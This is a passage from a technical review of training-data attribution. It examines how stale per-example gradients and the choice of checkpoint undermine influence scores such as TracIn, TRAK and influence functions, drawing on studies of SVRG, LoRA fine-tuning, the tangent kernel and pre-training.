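- After 2 per cent of an epoch, which is about 8 steps, the ratio was about one half, so ρ was about 0.75.
- After 11 per cent of an epoch, or about 43 steps, the ratio was above 1 for most of training, so ρ was below 0.5.
- With an epoch or more between snapshots, the ratio was about 2, so the old gradients were roughly uncorrelated with the new ones.

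Training lasted more than 220 epochs, so 8 steps is less than 0.01% of the run. According to Defazio and Bottou, taking snapshots more often, about every 43 steps, would have made training about ten times slower and still given worse results per epoch than SGD.

The conversion to ρ assumes that the old and new gradients have equal variances. If the standard deviation of the old gradients were 20 per cent larger or smaller than that of the new ones, a ratio of one half would give a ρ of 0.81 or 0.71 respectively, so the figure for 8 steps is fairly insensitive to this assumption. A ratio of 2 would give a ρ of 0.18 or −0.23, so gradients with that ratio are only approximately uncorrelated.

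Another limitation is that ρ gives the most weight to examples whose gradients are furthest from the average. A minority with large, erratic gradients, like the opposing groups Rosenfeld and Risteski found, could therefore account for much of the lost correlation, and the gradient of a typical image may have stayed accurate for longer.

### Distance travelled or curvature

Defazio and Bottou concluded that the larger networks' gradients go stale faster mainly because their parameters move further in the same number of steps, rather than because their loss is more sharply curved. They compared LeNet-5 with the DenseNet at epoch 50, and estimated curvature by dividing the change in a mini-batch's gradient since the snapshot by the distance the parameters had moved. The two networks had very similar curvature by this measure, but the DenseNet's parameters moved away from the snapshot much faster.

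They also replaced ReLU with ELU, a smooth activation function, to test whether the kink in ReLU was the cause. This helped a little, but SVRG still did not significantly reduce variance on the DenseNet.

The curvature comparison uses the average gradient of a mini-batch, in which changes to individual gradients partly cancel. The DenseNet's individual gradients could therefore have changed more per unit of distance without this showing up in the comparison.

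If distance is what matters, gradients should stay accurate for longer at a lower learning rate. This fits the results on the two larger networks, where SVRG increased the variance for most of each epoch until the learning rate fell tenfold at epoch 150, and helped only late in training. Defazio and Bottou tried to exploit this by switching SVRG on partway through training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but no switching point improved test accuracy. I would not conclude much from that, since less noise late in training does not necessarily make a model more accurate.

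### Using only part of an old gradient

An old gradient can still be useful if the optimiser subtracts only a fraction of it. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, multiply the correction g_i(θ̃) − ḡ(θ̃) by a coefficient α. The variance of the step is then V_new − 2α·Cov + α²·V_old, where Cov is the covariance of old and new gradients. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best coefficient:

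α* = Cov / V_old = ρ · (σ_new / σ_old)

Here σ is the standard deviation. If the old and new gradients have the same σ, α* equals ρ, and a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance remains. At ρ = 0.5, for instance, subtracting half of the old gradient removes a quarter of the variance, while subtracting all of it does not reduce the variance.

The best coefficient therefore estimates how much of the old gradient is still valid. Yin and colleagues computed it at every step for three small networks on CIFAR-10, taking a snapshot at the start of each epoch. It stayed near 1 for logistic regression, which has a single layer, but fell to about 0.6 for a two-layer network and about 0.4 for a four-layer one. In the deeper networks, its average over an epoch also fell as training went on. The ratio of standard deviations stayed close to 1 while the correlation dropped, so shrinking gradients alone don't explain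 the decline.

Logistic regression is a useful comparison because its gradients change only through the errors, and that evidently does little damage within an epoch.

SVRG's late improvement in the earlier experiments followed a tenfold cut in the learning rate, so it need not conflict with the decline over training. One possible cause of the decline is that a well-fitted example has a small gradient, which even a small change in the parameters can reverse, although Yin and colleagues did not test this.

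They also trained larger networks, including a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet. Its final training loss was 2.817 with AdamW alone, 3.309 with standard SVRG added, and 2.806 when the old gradient was scaled by a coefficient that fell steadily from 0.5 to zero. Subtracting the whole old gradient did a lot of harm and subtracting part of it barely helped, as one would expect if an example's old and current gradients were weakly correlated, though training loss is only indirect evidence of this.

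### Fine-tuning language models

Per-example gradients seem to change more slowly when developers fine-tune a language model. The model starts from weights that are already good, the learning rate is small, and the run may take only a few hundred steps.

In *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B for two epochs on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, saving a checkpoint every 10 steps. At each checkpoint, they computed the gradients of 1,000 held-out examples and of examples from several benchmarks, then used cosine similarity to compare the gradients' directions across checkpoints. The directions changed substantially in the first steps but soon settled. At the batch size in their main experiments, the whole run would have lasted about 156 steps. They concluded that a short warm-up is necessary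 and sufficient before computing gradients for data selection.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it may appear. A cosine includes whatever the examples have in common, so it can be high even when ρ is low. If the learning rate fell linearly, as in the paper's main experiments, the last checkpoints would have been close together anyway. The examples were also held out, whereas attribution concerns training examples, whose gradients are likely to change more as the model fits them.

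Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, measured influence scores instead of whole gradients. They studied LESS, a data-selection method that, according to Kim and colleagues, keeps the top-scoring 5 per cent of a pool for fine-tuning. LESS recomputes every example's gradient at several checkpoints, and Su and colleagues wanted to know how much of this recomputation is necessary.

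The experiments used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B for 132 steps, saving a checkpoint every 40 steps. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. The pool of training examples usually consisted of 5,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 5,000 general instructions from Dolly. An example's old score was the dot product of its gradient at an earlier checkpoint with the target task's gradient at a later one. The new score used the later checkpoint for both gradients.

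Between steps 80 and 120, the rank correlation of old and new scores ranged from 0.952 to 0.991 across seven combinations of model, pool and target. However, 10 to 22 per cent of the examples in the new top tenth were not in the old top tenth.

Gradients from step 40 were less reliable for the Qwen model. After 40 more steps, the rank correlation was still 0.91 to 0.92, but the top tenth by the old scores included only 63 per cent of the examples that belonged there. After 80 more steps, it included 57 to 60 per cent. For the Llama model, the figures were 86 and 77 per cent.

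The top tenth of a ranking can lose many of its members even when the rank correlation between old and new scores is high. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.987, the old and new top tenths would share 89 per cent of their members. In the Qwen experiment with that correlation, they shared 86 per cent. At a rank correlation of 0.911, the normal distribution gives 72 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in the experiment. The top tenth was therefore somewhat less stable than expected from the overall correlation, but most of the loss was expected.

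### Why the early steps are worse

How far the parameters moved explains part of the difference between early and late intervals. The learning rate fell linearly to zero, so it averaged a little over half its peak between steps 40 and 80 and a quarter of its peak between steps 80 and 120.

The distance the weights move cannot easily explain everything. Su and colleagues also ran a longer version with 396 steps. The sum of the learning rates, a rough guide to distance, was about five times as large over steps 80 to 320 of this run as over steps 40 to 80 of the short one. Yet gradients from step 80 recovered 69 per cent of the correct top tenth at step 320, compared with 63 per cent over the earlier interval in the short run.

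LoRA itself may contribute to these early changes. An adapter is the product of two matrices, one of which normally starts at zero. While that matrix is close to zero, the other receives almost no gradient, so the make-up of the gradient changes early in training. Su and colleagues also rescale gradients using the Adam optimiser's running averages, which cover only a few steps at the start. But LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Nikdan and colleagues also saw early changes during what appears to have been ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

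### What the high rank correlations leave out

A pool made from two very different sources can have a high rank correlation even if the order within each source is unstable. Suppose every mathematics problem scores above every general instruction at both checkpoints, but the order within each half is completely random. The rank correlation over the pool would still be 0.75. More generally, for two halves that never overlap,

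rank correlation over the pool = 0.75 + 0.25 × (average rank correlation within a source)

If the halves of the pool were fully separated in the Qwen experiments, a correlation of 0.987 over the whole pool would correspond to 0.95 within a source, 0.952 would correspond to 0.81, and the early value of 0.911 would correspond to 0.64. The separation was probably incomplete, so the correlations within a source may have been higher.

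Two results suggest that it was substantial. With a mathematics target, the top 1,000 examples were all mathematics problems. A clustering algorithm given only the stored gradients separated the two sources with 99.8 per cent purity.

Su and colleagues did not report results for a single-source pool, but one of their selections comes close. They divided each source into four groups by prompt length and took the best examples from each group, so differences between sources could not help. Between steps 80 and 120, the old scores then recovered 70 to 83 per cent of the right examples, compared with 78 to 90 per cent without the groups. Between steps 40 and 80, grouping lowered the Qwen model's figure from 63 per cent to about 46. Random selection would recover 10 per cent, so the old gradients were still informative, but much less so than a rank correlation above 0.9 suggests.

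LoRA could also make the gradients look more stable than they would be in full training. LoRA freezes the original weights, and the experiment computes gradients only for the adapters, so it does not measure how the gradients for the rest of the network change.

The effect of random projection is harder to judge. Su and colleagues compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers, which introduces an error of about 0.01 in a typical cosine. This error matters mainly for examples with nearly equal scores. The old and new gradients must go through the same projection, so an unchanged gradient has the same error both times. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the repeated error.

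A score also contains much less information than a gradient. If each gradient's component along the target's gradient stays fixed and everything else changes, the ranking does not change, even though the old and new gradients may be almost unrelated. For GSM8K, the target was an average over 100 validation examples, and I expect rankings for a single query to be less stable. The rank correlations from fine-tuning are therefore not directly comparable with the values of ρ from SVRG.

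### Recomputing only the top of the ranking

An example with a low old score rarely moves into the new top tenth, so Su and colleagues recompute gradients only for the 30 per cent of the pool with the highest old scores. Between steps 80 and 120, this recovered the new top tenth exactly in all seven settings, and the gradient computations took less than a third of the time. On the early intervals with the Qwen model, it recovered 90 to 93 per cent.

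They prove that the method is exact if it recomputes every example whose rescaled old score is no more than ε below the cut-off for selection. The old scores are rescaled to match the new ones as closely as possible, and ε is the largest remaining error.

A low rank correlation between old and new scores on the recomputed examples also warns that the old gradients are too old. Within this 30 per cent, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.65 on the Qwen model's early intervals, and at least 0.81 between steps 80 and 120 in the settings where it was reported. The correlation over the whole pool gives much less warning, since its lowest early value was still about 0.91.

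A method can reproduce the recomputed scores and still select poor training data. When Su and colleagues trained the Qwen model on the top tenth of examples by fully recomputed score, without balancing sources or lengths, it solved 26.3 per cent of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 38.9 per cent after training on randomly chosen examples.

### How the tangent kernel changes

The neural tangent kernel, the table of dot products between output gradients, gives a view of whole training runs. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, define the distance between the kernels K and K′ at two moments as

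S = 1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

where ⟨K, K′⟩ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The distance is zero if the tables are the same up to scale. For two examples with output gradients of length 1, going from a dot product of 0 to one of 0.5 gives a distance of about 0.11. Dividing the distance between two nearby moments by the time between them gives the kernel velocity.

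In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kernel changed very fast for the first two or three epochs and then at a slower, roughly constant speed. The same happened with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown was not simply due to a falling learning rate. The set of ReLU units active for each image also changed quickly at first and more slowly later.

Fort and colleagues then tested how soon the slopes become good enough to freeze. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training. Freezing the slopes after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of freezing them at the start. Freezing them after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as full training. The experiment measured overall accuracy, not the gradients of individual images.

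The kernel can change at a constant speed without moving steadily further from where it started. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured its distance from fixed reference points in small image classifiers. After about 2,000 steps, the distance from a reference kernel increased and then levelled off. The kernel kept changing in this second phase, but within a narrow region. Where this happens, the error from using an old kernel stops growing after a while. Zhou and colleagues also report a case in which the kernel kept changing and had no clear second phase.

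Kernel measurements are only partly relevant to attribution because they omit the changing errors and any rotation shared by all the output gradients. If two output gradients turn from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), every dot product within each pair stays the same and the kernel distance is zero, but each gradient is now perpendicular to its old direction. A stable kernel therefore supports comparing an example and a query at the same checkpoint, but not combining an old gradient of the example with a new gradient of the query, as Su and colleagues do.

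### Pre-training

Few studies have directly measured how per-example gradients change during language model pre-training. Nikdan and colleagues warn that gradients may shift substantially over such long runs, so selecting data only once would probably not be enough, but they did not test this.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a related measurement on Pythia-1.4B, an open model trained for 143,000 steps. The paper's contribution score for an example depends on the run's final parameters. The experiment replaced these with the parameters from an earlier checkpoint and recomputed the scores of 1,000 examples in each of five stretches of training.

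When the checkpoint at step 140,000 was the reference, the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.997, and the top 5 per cent of each ranking shared 97 per cent of their members. Much earlier reference checkpoints, going back to step 30,000, gave markedly different rankings. This tests the choice of reference point, not old example gradients. Stability is also easiest to achieve over the last 3,000 steps, because the learning rate is normally low by then and the parameters move little.

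The best indirect evidence is that the linear approximations of Meterez and colleagues became inaccurate much faster early in pre-training than near the end. Together with the results from image classifiers and fine-tuning, this makes it likely that gradients change quickly early in pre-training, but it does not show how fast they change for individual documents.

The table lists the main measurements. The measure of agreement varies between rows, so only rows with the same measure are comparable.

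| Source | Setting | Distance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defazio and Bottou | LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, first phase of training | Up to one epoch (391 steps) | ρ about 0.88 falling to 0.75 |
| Defazio and Bottou | ResNet-110 and DenseNet on CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | ρ about 0.75 |
| Defazio and Bottou | The same two networks, epochs 10 to 150 | 43 steps | ρ below 0.5 |
| Defazio and Bottou | The same two networks, epochs 10 to 150 | One epoch or more | ρ about 0 |
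| Yin and colleagues | Four-layer network on CIFAR-10 | Up to one epoch | Best coefficient falls to about 0.4 |
| Su and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, from step 40 | 40 steps | Rank correlation of scores 0.91 to 0.92; 63% of top tenth |
| Su and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning, seven settings, from step 80 | 40 steps | Rank correlation of scores 0.952 to 0.991; 78 to 90% of top tenth |
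| Su and colleagues | Longer LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, from step 80 | 240 steps | 69% of top tenth |
| *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* | Pre-training of Pythia-1.4B, with only the reference point changed | Last 3,000 of 143,000 steps | Rank correlation of scores 0.997; 97% of top twentieth |

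## What goes wrong when a score rests on one gradient or a few checkpoints

An influence score is usually a dot product of two gradients, sometimes with an inverse Hessian between them. If the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, a small change in the direction of either one can change the score's sign.

### How a change in the gradient enters the score

Suppose someone computes both gradients at θ, but the training step of interest took place at θ + δ. To first order, the gradients there were g_i + H_i δ and g_q + H_q δ, where H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss. Multiplying out gives

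g_q(θ + δ)·g_i(θ + δ) ≈ g_q·g_i + g_q·H_i δ + g_i·H_q δ + (H_q δ)·(H_i δ)

The first term is the score at θ. The second comes from the change in the example's gradient, and the third from the change in the query's gradient. The fourth matters only when both gradients have changed a lot.

Take the second term alone. Let c be the cosine between g_q and g_i, let r be the length of the change H_i δ divided by the length of g_i, and let a be the cosine between that change and g_q. Then

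new score / old score = 1 + ra/c

The sign reverses when ra is opposite in sign to c and larger in size. In high dimensions c is usually small. For example, two random directions in a million-dimensional space have a cosine of around 0.001. Real gradients are more similar than that, but most pairs of examples are barely related.

With c = 0.02, r = 0.1 and a = −0.3, the ratio is −0.5, so an example that looked helpful now looks harmful, although its gradient has changed by only a tenth of its length. If the change is perpendicular to the old gradient, the cosine between old and new is 0.995. If c were 0.5, the same change would lower the score by 6 per cent.

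A change in a random direction distorts the score much less, because it is also nearly perpendicular to g_q. With a = −0.001, even a change as long as the gradient would lower a score of 0.02 by only 5 per cent. Changes along directions that matter to the query do more harm, and training produces many of them. At the edge of stability, for instance, the parameters swing along a few steep directions that affect many examples at once.

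Suppose both gradients have length 1 and overlap only along one steep direction, where the query's component is 0.2 and the example's is 0.1. The score is their dot product, 0.02. The parameters then swing, changing the example's component to −0.05 and the query's to −0.1. The example's new gradient has a cosine of 0.989 with its old one, but its dot product with the query's old gradient is −0.01, which has the wrong sign. Recomputing both gradients gives 0.005. Here a score that mixes checkpoints is worse than one that takes both gradients from the same checkpoint, though this isn't guaranteed in general.

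The ranking of examples is less stable than the signs of their scores. If two examples score 0.020 and 0.018, a change of just over 0.002 in one score can swap their order, while reversing the sign of the first would take a change of just over 0.020.

The same terms appear in the influence function. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) works out how influence scores respond when a change in the training data moves the parameters. The response has one term for the example's gradient, one for the query's, and a further one for the change in the Hessian. Earlier work kept only the Hessian term, and omitting the other two leaves an error proportional to the size of the data change.

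### Where each method measures the gradient and where it uses it

| Method | Where it measures the gradient | Where it uses the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product at the final checkpoint | The end of training | Every earlier step that used the example |
| TracIn with saved checkpoints | A few moments in the run | All the steps in between |
| Influence function | The final parameters, converged or not | A model trained without the example |
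| Records of neuron shifts | The step that used the example | The neuron's role in the finished model |

The final-checkpoint dot product leaves the longest gap between training on an example and measuring its gradient. Processing many checkpoints takes a lot of compute, so people often use only the last one, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes. A document that the model saw near the start of pre-training is then scored by its gradient at the end, which may come mostly from the words the model still predicts badly. Using a cosine instead of a dot product does not recover the direction the gradient had when the model trained on the document. A single checkpoint can also fail when it comes from the start of the period being studied. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), such scores had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) between −0.08 and 0.21 on six stretches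 of training.

TracIn uses several checkpoints, so each one represents a shorter stretch of training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* tests this approximation on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, by comparing each example's exact contribution at the step that used it with an estimate from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

| Stretch of training | Correlation with the exact contribution | Share of variance explained |
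|---|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.62 | 39% |
| Steps 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.81 | 65% |
| Steps 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.95 | 90% |

With the same spacing between checkpoints, the checkpoint estimate is poor early in pre-training and good late. These figures measure an example's contribution by how far its update moves the model towards its final parameters, not by how far it lowers the loss on a query. The direction to the final parameters is the same for every example at a given step and changes slowly. Over a long interval, a single query's gradient has neither advantage, so scores for individual queries may well be less accurate than these figures suggest.

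Besides saving computation, spaced checkpoints give identical examples the same score. If training uses two copies of an example at different steps, scores computed at those exact steps will almost certainly differ. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) concludes that the checkpoint version is closer to an example's expected influence before its place in the training order is known. Expected influence is a reasonable measure for valuing data, but it is less useful for working out what a document did in a particular run.

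The influence function has a different problem. Its derivation assumes the model is at a minimum, which a model still in training has not reached. Lee and colleagues call the classical formula ill-defined for neural networks, especially at intermediate checkpoints, because the Hessian often has no inverse. Damping makes it possible to compute a score, but the score then depends on the amount of damping as well as on the checkpoint.

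The fourth row of the table is unusual because the gradient is not stale. In one interpretability experiment, researchers trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text and recorded how much each example moved each weight at every step. The records for one small model took up 882 gigabytes, even without the weights that link words to the network. The researchers separated each batch into single examples because records for whole batches had shown no discernible connection between the text and the weights. They kept the 1,000 largest weight changes in each step and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused them. Then they switched off the neurons concerned to see whether the model's predictions of those words changed.

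The method linked 46 neurons to training data, and 23 of them showed at least some connection to specific words. Large shifts in one neuron, for example, often came from examples containing the word "war". Switching that neuron off changed the prediction in 56 per cent of the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" with the neuron either on or off. But it also changed the prediction in 57 per cent of the corresponding cases for "film", a word that the shifts had not singled out for this neuron.

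This is evidence about groups of examples. The researchers considered a word only if it appeared at least 20 times in the text behind a neuron's shifts, so the test does not establish that any one example gave the neuron its role. An exact record of a weight change also does not show whether the change lasted, because later steps can reverse it or build on it.

### Which assumptions of influence functions fail

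Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind these scores to find out why the scores predict the effects of retraining so badly. They conclude that four of the assumptions can be repaired.

Schioppa and colleagues prove that the influence function does not require the loss to be convex, or even the trained parameters to be at a minimum, although non-convexity is the best-known objection to using it on neural networks. If the Hessian is invertible, there is a point near the trained parameters where the reweighted loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at the trained parameters. The influence function gives the first-order change in parameters needed to reach that point. The theorem does not guarantee that retraining on the reweighted data would end there.

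Inverting the Hessian is also difficult in practice, because most of its eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) lie near zero and some are negative. In experiments with a ResNet, the damping was around 0.0001 while the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, so the damping was too small to make the curvature positive. One suggested remedy is to work only in the directions of largest curvature. The numerical solver also matters. The usual one, conjugate gradient, requires positive curvature, and the scores it produced had no predictive power, while scores from a solver without that requirement had some. The solver may therefore partly explain the poor results in a few of the more pessimistic reports on influence functions.

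TracIn needs no Hessian and follows the actual path of training, but it treats the steps as separate contributions that simply add up. Let d_t be the displacement of the parameters at step t that results from giving example i a little extra weight. For plain SGD, and per unit of extra weight, it develops as

d_{t+1} = d_t − η H_t d_t − η g_i

where H_t is the Hessian of the loss at step t and the last term is present only when the step uses example i. TracIn leaves out the middle term. Along a direction with curvature a, that term multiplies an existing displacement by 1 − ηa at every step. If ηa is 0.01, the displacement falls to 37 per cent of its size after 100 steps. If the curvature is negative and equally strong, it grows to 270 per cent. TracIn counts it at 100 per cent in both cases, however accurate the gradients are.

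Schioppa and colleagues could not repair one assumption, that the effect of reweighting an example stays small enough for a first-order formula. They prove an upper bound on the distance between the original and the reweighted run, and the bound grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. When they gave 16 examples extra weight and continued training, the measured distance also grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly, although upper bounds of this kind are often far too pessimistic. This happened with both BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

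### How long the predictions hold

To see how this affects the scores, they computed the influence of 32 training examples on 16 test examples at one checkpoint. For each training example, they continued training from that checkpoint with slightly less weight on the example, and compared the test losses with those of an unmodified continuation. Both runs used the same batch order and random dropout choices, so only the reweighting differed. They repeated this with nine selections of examples and tracked the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss at every step.

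For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then dropped quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at about 0.3 and faded more slowly. The correlation for BERT also lasted longer with plain SGD than with Adam. Using three checkpoints for TracIn instead of one did not help, and the peak was slightly lower.

The experiment measures the combined effect of everything that goes wrong after the checkpoint. The gradients change, and the displacement grows or shrinks in ways the score doesn't account for, but the correlation doesn't show how much each contributes. Three checkpoints did no better than one, which suggests that staleness was not the whole problem. This is a weak test, though, because a score computed from three checkpoints still leaves out the Hessian term.

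Koh and Liang still found a high correlation after 30,000 further steps, so fading is not always this fast. The two experiments differ in the network, the damping and the amount of weight removed, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge influence scores over a limited number of fine-tuning steps instead of by retraining from scratch. This is consistent with the mathematics, but it gives up much of what people wanted from attribution, because predicting what a few more steps would do to a finished model doesn't explain how the model came to be that way.

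### Influence that changes sign between stages

Sometimes a score changes sign because the example's effect has changed, not because the score is wrong. Lee and colleagues studied this in a small network that learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network first learns to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then one mammal from another.

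While a network is learning to tell animals from plants, training on a dog example improves its predictions for a sparrow, since both are animals. Once the network starts learning to tell mammals from birds, training on the same dog example makes those predictions worse, because it pushes them towards "mammal".

In a simplified version with two parameters, the first governs features that all animals share, and the second governs features that separate mammals from birds.

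| Stage | Dog's gradient | Sparrow's gradient | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what animals share | (−1, 0.1) | (−1, −0.1) | 0.99 |
| Separating mammals from birds | (−0.05, 0.5) | (−0.05, −0.5) | −0.25 |

Each row is correct for its own stage. A score from the later checkpoint alone would mark the dog as harmful to the sparrow, even though it helped more than it hurt across both stages. Adding the rows gives 0.74, which has the right sign but doesn't show the later conflict.

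Lee and colleagues tracked these changes with a score built from the covariance of two examples' losses over nearby parameter settings. To check the score, they retrained without the dog and compared the losses throughout the run. The changes in loss matched the score's pattern, including its changes of sign. They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it raised the cat's loss most at around epoch 3,000 and lowered that loss most at around epoch 6,000. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier.

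This is strong evidence because it comes from intervening in training rather than from another score. However, the network is very small, and the dog is one of only eight examples. Removing one document from billions would disturb the stages of learning far less, although the document's timing within those stages could still matter.

The results for language models concern types of token, not single documents. In Pythia-14M, opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but this quickly reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence among tokens that repeat an earlier sequence in the same text strengthened until about step 30,000 and then declined. In a separate model trained from scratch, giving such repetitions extra weight sped up the model's learning to use them much more when it was done just as that learning began than when it was done beforehand.

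Positive and negative contributions from different stages of training can cancel in a sum such as TracIn's. Lee and colleagues accept that the total itself may still be correct. But an example with a score near zero may have done nothing, or it may have helped a great deal at one stage and harmed a great deal at another. The difference matters to someone tracing where a behaviour came from.

### The checkpoint as a setting to tune

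If the gradient changes through training, the choice of checkpoint should affect how well a score performs. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of several attribution methods, including TracIn, TRAK and influence functions, and measured the LDS against 50 retrained models. The choice of checkpoint epoch had a marked effect on the LDS, but most earlier papers had not treated it as a setting.

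More training can lower the LDS. The fifth epoch was the best choice for a simple network on MNIST but performed poorly for a ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. One possible reason is that well-fitted examples have small, easily reversed gradients, but nobody appears to have tested this directly.

Finding the best checkpoint is possible in principle, but it requires retraining the model many times, which attribution methods are meant to avoid. The settings also interact. TRAK and a related method became more sensitive to damping when they kept more numbers per gradient. For one version of the influence function, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Someone who reports a score for a large language model has usually chosen both settings without being able to check either.

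Comparing scores between checkpoints is risky for the same reason. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) examines how an example's influence changes when someone rewrites its response. The comparison holds the checkpoint, the query's gradient and the curvature fixed, so only the example's gradient changes. If the scores came from two different models, a rise from 2 to 3 could be due to the new text, different curvature or longer gradients.

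### Rankings with a guarantee

Li and colleagues offer a way to certify the stability of TRAK scores. They give each score an interval containing every value it could take under changes to the training data up to a given size. If the intervals of two examples do not overlap, no change within that limit can reverse their order. On CIFAR-10 they certified 68.7 per cent of the pairs they compared, but none when they measured changes to the data by Euclidean distance.

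The guarantee covers changes to the data, but not a different checkpoint, a different seed or the movement of the parameters during training. The experiment also left out most of that movement by design, because it trained only the last layer (5,130 parameters) of a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. The layers below stayed fixed, so the gradient of each output with respect to the trained weights could not change as it does when the full network is trained.

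The jump from 0 to 68.7 per cent comes from a change in the measure of distance, since the underlying TRAK scores are the same in both cases. The successful version gives more weight to changes in directions where the data vary little, so a limit of a given size allows a different set of changes under each measure. The result shows that the choice of measure decides whether a useful guarantee is possible, not that the scores have become steadier.

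### Scores that are useful without predicting retraining

Defenders of influence scores can reply that the scores may be useful even if they fail to predict what retraining would do. When a model misclassified a test example, Schioppa and colleagues used the scores to find the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, changed their labels to the right one, and trained for at most 50 more steps. With BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples of the same class. With the ResNet, the success rate rose by only 2 per cent on average. Such brief training keeps the model close to the checkpoint, where the scores are most accurate.

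Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Under the Influence*, asking whether the highest-scoring training sentences are related to the behaviour in question. They picked a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence they could find that contained it. They then trained one GPT-2-style model on the full text and another on the filtered text, with between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which gave them good reason to think the removed sentences had taught the full model the answer. They then scored a sample of about five million sentences and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

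They compared three methods, all using gradients from the end of training. GradSim is plain gradient similarity, while TrackStar and K-FAC each add an approximate correction for curvature. For the main ranking, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the query from its influence on the correct version. The best results for the largest models were as follows.

| Property | Example of a query | Share of the top ten with the property |
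|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | Up to 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | A capital and its country | Up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | A capital and its country | Up to 26% |

GradSim was consistently the weakest. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. All three took their gradients from the same final model, so comparing them shows how much correcting for curvature helps, but not how much staleness matters.

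Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Counting only exact matches therefore understates how much of the ranking is relevant. But BM25, a standard search method that matches words and uses no gradients, scored perfectly on reflexive pronouns and equalled the best influence method on word order in questions. It did worse on the other properties in this ranking, though it improved substantially on facts when the ranking used only the correct version of the query.

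Subtracting the influence on a wrong answer also helps the methods, but an investigator may not have a wrong answer to use. For reflexives and words that need a negation, ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough. The factual results rest on only 52 facts in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia, the ones that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed throughout.

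Their results are evidence that final-checkpoint scores aren't just noise, since the top of the ranking often contains the right kind of sentence. But the retraining removed all the sentences with a property at once, so it confirms only that the group mattered. A gradient at the end of training can still reflect what a sentence is about after it has stopped reflecting how training on that sentence changed the model. Finding ten sentences with the right construction can help someone decide what kind of data to add or remove. Assigning blame or payment for one of those ten would require evidence of that sentence's individual effect, which this experiment was not designed to provide.

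## Why removing one example has different effects in different training runs

Retraining a model without one example may not show what that example did, because two runs on the same data give different models. When the training set has thousands of examples, the difference between two such runs is usually much larger than the effect of removing one example. If an influence score disagrees with a leave-one-out experiment, the score may be wrong, or the experiment might have come out differently with another random seed.

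### How two nearly identical runs separate

Suppose two runs share their starting parameters and their batches, but one omits example i. They are identical until the first batch that contains i. In a batch of 128, the missing gradient changes that step by η g_i/128, so the two sets of parameters now differ by a small amount δ. This difference then evolves like the displacement d_t in the discussion of TracIn, growing in directions where the curvature is negative or above 2/η. The gradient of every other example j also differs between the runs by about H_j δ, so the same data begin to produce different updates in the two models.

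Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how small a gap is enough to separate two runs. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to some step, copied it, changed the weights of one copy slightly, and trained both copies to the end with the same batches and image augmentations. They also made the computation fully deterministic, and confirmed that two copies stayed exactly identical if neither was changed. The change pointed either along the gradient of a random mini-batch or in a random direction. They compared the finished networks in four ways:

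- the distance between the two parameter vectors;
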